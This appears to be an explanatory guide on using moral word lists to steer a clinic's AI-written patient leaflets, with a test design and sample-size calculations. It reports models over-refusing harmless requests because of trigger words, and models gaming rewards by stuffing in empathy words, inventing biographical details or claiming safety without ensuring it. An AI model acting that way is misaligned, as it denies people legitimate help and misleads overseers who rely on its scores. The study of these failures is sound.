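A domain lexicon can reduce this distortion if people check each entry in context. A general blocklist containing "sex" would discard a page about preventing HIV, while a list made for a drug clinic would not need to include the word. But calculating weights from labelled documents could make the problem worse. If homeless patients appear mostly in the complaints file, "homeless" will get a negative weight, and a re-ranker will then rank leaflets that mention them lower. The clinic should look up the name of every group it serves in the lexicon and set its weight to zero. It should also score pairs of texts that differ only in the group they name or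 the dialect they use, since other words can introduce the same bias.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse safe ones that contain similar words. *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of test prompts, attributes this to "lexical overfitting", in which a word such as "killing" leads to a refusal regardless of the rest of the request. Even GPT-4, which rarely failed the test, refused to give an email address for Britain's National Health Service.

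*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how harmless words acquire this effect. Safety training uses examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, such as a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. Training on that example links refusal to theft, but also to filing cabinets, offices and the phrase "explain the steps". The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each request and keep everything else. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the resulting harmless requests before safety training and 100% afterwards. When harmless examples carried 80% of the training weight, it still refused 71%.

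Their remedy is to train on harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. They wrote 248 of these and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from a standard collection. The table gives results for the Llama model.

| Share of requests | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
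| Harmless but dangerous-looking requests refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented most of the absurd refusals but slightly reduced safety. The paper reports that the examples brought refusals below the original level, but in its results the Llama model refused more than before on all five harmless collections. The figures are more extreme than a commercial chatbot's would be, because the team started with models that had little safety training and fine-tuned them on a narrow set of examples.

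Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how single words affect refusals in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed it by 2 points at most. They also added unrelated words to harmless requests that one model almost never refused. The ten words with the strongest effect raised its refusal rate by 37 points more than neutral words of the same length did. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

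A prompt that lists the vice half of a moral lexicon as words to avoid might cause a refusal, because that half contains words for violence and abuse. Zhang and colleagues did not test moral lexicons, and the words with the strongest effect in their experiment were sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. The ranking of words also differed between models, so a list that is safe with one model may cause refusals with another.

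A clinic's own list of words to avoid would probably be riskier than a general one, because the clinic's list would include insults for drug users. The clinic can keep those words out of the prompt and check the finished draft for them instead. It can also use the entries in a domain lexicon to choose harmless requests to test before patients make them. A clinic that trains a model can use requests about overdoses and clean needles as matched examples.

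### Higher scores without better text

A generator trained to raise a lexicon score will tend to do so in the easiest way. Suppose a 150-word letter threatens a fee for missed appointments and contains three words from the clinic's list of virtues, for a score of 3/150, or 0.020. The sentence "We care about you and support your recovery" adds three more listed words and raises the score to 6/158, or 0.038. The score almost doubles, although the letter still threatens the same fee. Adding "Call us and we will find another time" instead would help the patient more, but it would lower the score to 3/158, or 0.019.

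Researchers have observed similar behaviour with other scores. *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (2023) describes training a Chinese version of GPT-2 to rewrite a chatbot's replies to be more empathetic. The reward combined the output of an empathy classifier, which had an F1 of 0.90, with measures of fluency and relevance. When the developers removed the penalty for repetition, the model exploited the reward by repeating empathetic terms.

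The clearest figures come from rewarding detail rather than morality. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model learned to write biographies using a reward with three components, including detail and correctness. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model padded the biographies with exact dates, institutions and awards, many of them false. The combined score still looked good, so anyone tracking only that would have missed the problem.

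*Echo-N1* (2025) reports that training on outcomes alone quickly pushed an empathy signal to its limit, after which results on held-out examples got worse. Its empathy scorer was right 93% of the time on familiar material but only 69% on unfamiliar material, which a generator soon produces during training. Refusals can also earn undeserved rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the example of an overly cautious reply that declines to help and recommends exercise and sleep. In another case, from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a small model opened nearly every reply with "Unfortunately" and a phrase such as "I must disclose".

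None of these studies used a moral lexicon as the reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, came close when they fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten authority words from MFD 2.0, but only to check whether their measure could recover those words. They did not report whether the model's advice became more authoritarian. The case against lexicon rewards therefore rests on how the score is calculated and on how other rewards behave. The Patronus agents earned credit for care by walking towards danger, which shows that moral labels can be exploited in much the same way.

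*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the general problem linguistic reward hacking and gives the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without having done so. The survey suggests watching for scores that rise while human preferences do not, and basing the reward on several wordings of the same standard. With a lexicon, the builder could leave a third of the entries out of training. If only the words used in training become more frequent in the model's text, the model has probably learned the list.

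A domain lexicon is likely to make this distortion worse when used as a reward. It is short, and its virtue words fit almost any leaflet, so a generator can insert them without making the text much less fluent. Phrases with a stable meaning are somewhat harder to misuse, but the closure notice already scored well because it contained "harm reduction". The clinic would do better to use its list to find sentences for a person to review.

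### One community's usage as the standard

A lexicon reflects its makers' judgement of which words are good. When a system uses the lexicon to choose or reward text, other people's writing moves towards its makers' usage. Language models have a similar effect even without a list. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found this when GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polished people's texts.

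The prompts were neutral, for example to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning, but in most comparisons they varied less in complexity than the originals. Sourati and colleagues then used classifiers to predict the writers' traits. On average, the classifiers were less accurate on rewritten texts, and their errors were skewed towards classifying the writers as older, male and Democratic, with stronger moral concerns but less empathy. That combination should worry a clinic that wants compassionate leaflets, although these are classifier predictions and patients may read the texts differently.

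To test how rewriting affected moral vocabulary, the team used the Facebook posts from the earlier attempt to predict people's moral concerns from their words. They correlated writers' questionnaire scores with their use of MFD 2.0 words, before and after rewriting. The last column gives the range over three models and two prompts.

| Writer's concern | Words from MFD 2.0 | Correlation, original | Correlation, rewritten |
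|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | Sanctity, virtue | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Authority | Sanctity, virtue | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Purity | Sanctity, vice | −0.06 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Fairness | Authority, vice | −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| Care | Authority, vice | −0.06 | −0.06 to −0.03 |

People with strong purity concerns used more words like "sacred", and this link survived rewriting, though Llama weakened it. The three links with vice words were already weak, and none was statistically significant after rewriting. Rewriting didn't necessarily erase all three, though. One of Llama's rewrites left the link between care and authority words unchanged at −0.06, but it wasn't significant, apparently because the result rested on fewer texts. The evidence that rewriting erased a link is stronger for purity and sanctity vices, where five of the six correlations ended up between −0.02 and 0.02.

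So a researcher who applied MFD 2.0 to polished posts could still identify people with strong purity concerns but would learn little about most other concerns. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may preserve more or less of a writer's style.

Replacing the list with a reward model doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because the reward model inherits some of its base model's values. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score 2,040 words from MFD 2.0 as one-word answers to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama ranked authority and fairness words higher than models built on Gemma did, and care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. The pattern was less clear when the question asked for the worst thing. In a related comparison of values such as freedom and love, the two families still differed when the team trained reward models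 on identical data.

A domain lexicon replaces the word usage of a distant community with that of a closer one, which is an improvement if the leaflets' readers rated the words. But patients also differ in their usage. Some people in recovery say "I got clean" with pride, and a list that marks the phrase as a vice would lead a generator to correct their wording. The clinic can limit the damage by not applying the list to quotations or patients' own stories, and by having several groups of patients rate the words separately.

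### Five versions of the same leaflet

The clinic can test whether its lexicon does more good than harm by having one model write the same texts in five ways. The model writes each text from a brief, such as "Write a leaflet for patients who have missed two appointments", and a fact sheet.

| Version | What the prompt adds to the brief |
|---|---|
| No list | Nothing |
| Plain instruction | "Write with compassion." |
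| General lexicon | The same instruction, then "Use these words where they fit" and 40 care words from a general lexicon |
| Domain lexicon | The same two sentences and 40 entries from the clinic's lexicon |
| Placebo list | The same two sentences and 40 neutral words |

Four versions include the request for compassion, so any difference between the domain lexicon and the plain instruction comes from adding a list. The placebo shows whether that list needs moral words. All three lists are the same length, because a longer list could change the text by itself. They contain only words to use, since words to avoid might trigger refusals.

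The clinic can build the placebo by giving each entry a neutral counterpart of about the same length and frequency. "Support" might become "morning", "welcome" might become "printed", and "safe" might become "desk". Zhang and colleagues made similar pairs, such as "bomb" and "garden". A few patients should confirm that the substitutes are neutral. The substitutes should also suit a leaflet, because random adjectives like those in *Encoding Values* could themselves make the text worse, and the other lists would then look better by comparison.

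The briefs should come from the clinic's real work, and nobody should have used them to choose entries for the lexicon. Some should involve overdoses or needles, which could cause the model to refuse. Others should name groups of patients, or ask for a reply to a message written in dialect. A few, such as a notice of opening hours, should need no moral language, to test whether using the list adds it anyway.

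### What to measure

The stated aim is compassion, so patients should rate how compassionately each text is written for its reader, from 1 to 5, without knowing which version they are reading. Averaging three ratings per text will even out some of the differences between raters. Counting moral words can't replace these ratings, because the count did not correlate with readers' ratings in the study of news summaries.

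A member of staff should separately count factual errors and omissions against the fact sheet. This result needs its own column because, as the biographies show, a total can stay high even when correctness halves.

Identifying refusals also requires a human reader, or at least a carefully tested language model. Many studies search replies for phrases typical of refusals. The list in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes "I cannot assist", but also "legally", "self-care" and "harm reduction". A helpful leaflet about harm reduction would therefore count as a refusal, and if the domain lexicon added that phrase to a text, it would appear to have caused a refusal. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model look for a sentence that declines the request, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of another model.

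Patients can judge tone by saying whether the text sounds natural, preachy or condescending. Tone is separate from compassion because a text can offer kindness in a tiresome way.

If the clinic also wants an automatic score, it should use a scorer that wasn't used to write or select the texts. Even an independent scorer may respond to surface wording. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic phrases can sway language models that judge safety, including those that usually agree with people. It recommends asking about specific content, such as whether a text contains misinformation. The clinic could ask whether the leaflet explains how to rebook. It can also test the scorer by inserting list words into finished texts without changing what they offer. If the score rises, the scorer isn't suitable for this comparison.

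### How many texts the test needs

Because every version starts from the same brief, the clinic can subtract one rating from the other for each brief and average the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some subjects being easier to write about. The number of briefs needed for one comparison is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / d)²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a difference of size d if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. If the clinic wants to detect 0.25 points and s is 0.7, then

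n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.7 / 0.25)² = 7.84² ≈ 61.5

so it needs 62 briefs. The usual t-test requires about two more.

Five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and testing them all at the 5% level would make a false discovery much more likely. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This raises z₁ and therefore the number of briefs needed.

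| Comparisons | Significance level for each | z₁ | Briefs | Texts in all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | 5% | 1.96 | 62 | 310 |
| Domain lexicon against each other version | 1.25% | 2.50 | 88 | 440 |
| All ten pairs | 0.5% | 2.81 | 105 | 525 |

The four comparisons with the domain lexicon answer the clinic's question, so 88 briefs are a reasonable target, which means 1,320 ratings at three per text. A clinic that can't collect that many could name one comparison in advance as decisive, preferably the one with the plain instruction, and treat the others as exploratory. Holm's version of the correction, which Zhang and colleagues used, is slightly less strict and needs no extra data. Factual errors, refusals and tone add further comparisons, and the clinic should decide beforehand how much harm it would accept on these.

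The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If s is 1.0 instead of 0.7, a single comparison takes 126 briefs, so the clinic should first estimate s from about 20. Smaller effects take more briefs to detect. In the study of news summaries, the list improved the crowd's ratings by 0.18 points over the direct prompt, and detecting a difference of that size with s at 0.7 would take 119 pairs. Rare events are even harder to compare. If 1% of replies are refusals, 88 briefs will produce about one per version, which is too few. To compare refusals, the clinic can run the riskiest briefs many more times, since counting refusals takes less work than rating leaflets.

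### Reading the results

In the table, "better" refers to patients' ratings of compassion unless it says otherwise.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain lexicon better than all four other versions | The clinic's entries improve the text |
| Domain and general lexicons equally good, both better than the placebo and the instruction | Moral words help, but adapting them to the clinic adds nothing noticeable |
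| All three lists equally good and better than the instruction | Any list helps, perhaps by making the text longer or more concrete |
| Instruction as good as the domain lexicon, both better than no list | The request for compassion is enough |
| Placebo worse than the instruction, domain lexicon equal to it | Lists disturb the writing, and the clinic's words only make up for this |
| Domain lexicon has the most moral words or the highest automatic score, but no better ratings | The list changes only the vocabulary |
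| Domain lexicon better on compassion, but with more errors, refusals or complaints about tone | The gain has a cost that may outweigh it |
| Domain lexicon better for some groups of patients and worse for others | The list favours one group's usage |
| No difference between any versions | The model already writes compassionately, or the test is too small |

The lack of a significant difference between the domain lexicon and the plain instruction doesn't show that they are equally good. Suppose the clinic hopes the lexicon will score 0.25 points higher than the plain instruction, and the test finds a difference of 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.25. The lexicon might do nothing, or it might bring the full improvement. If the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.12, the clinic could rule out a gain of 0.25 and drop the lexicon.
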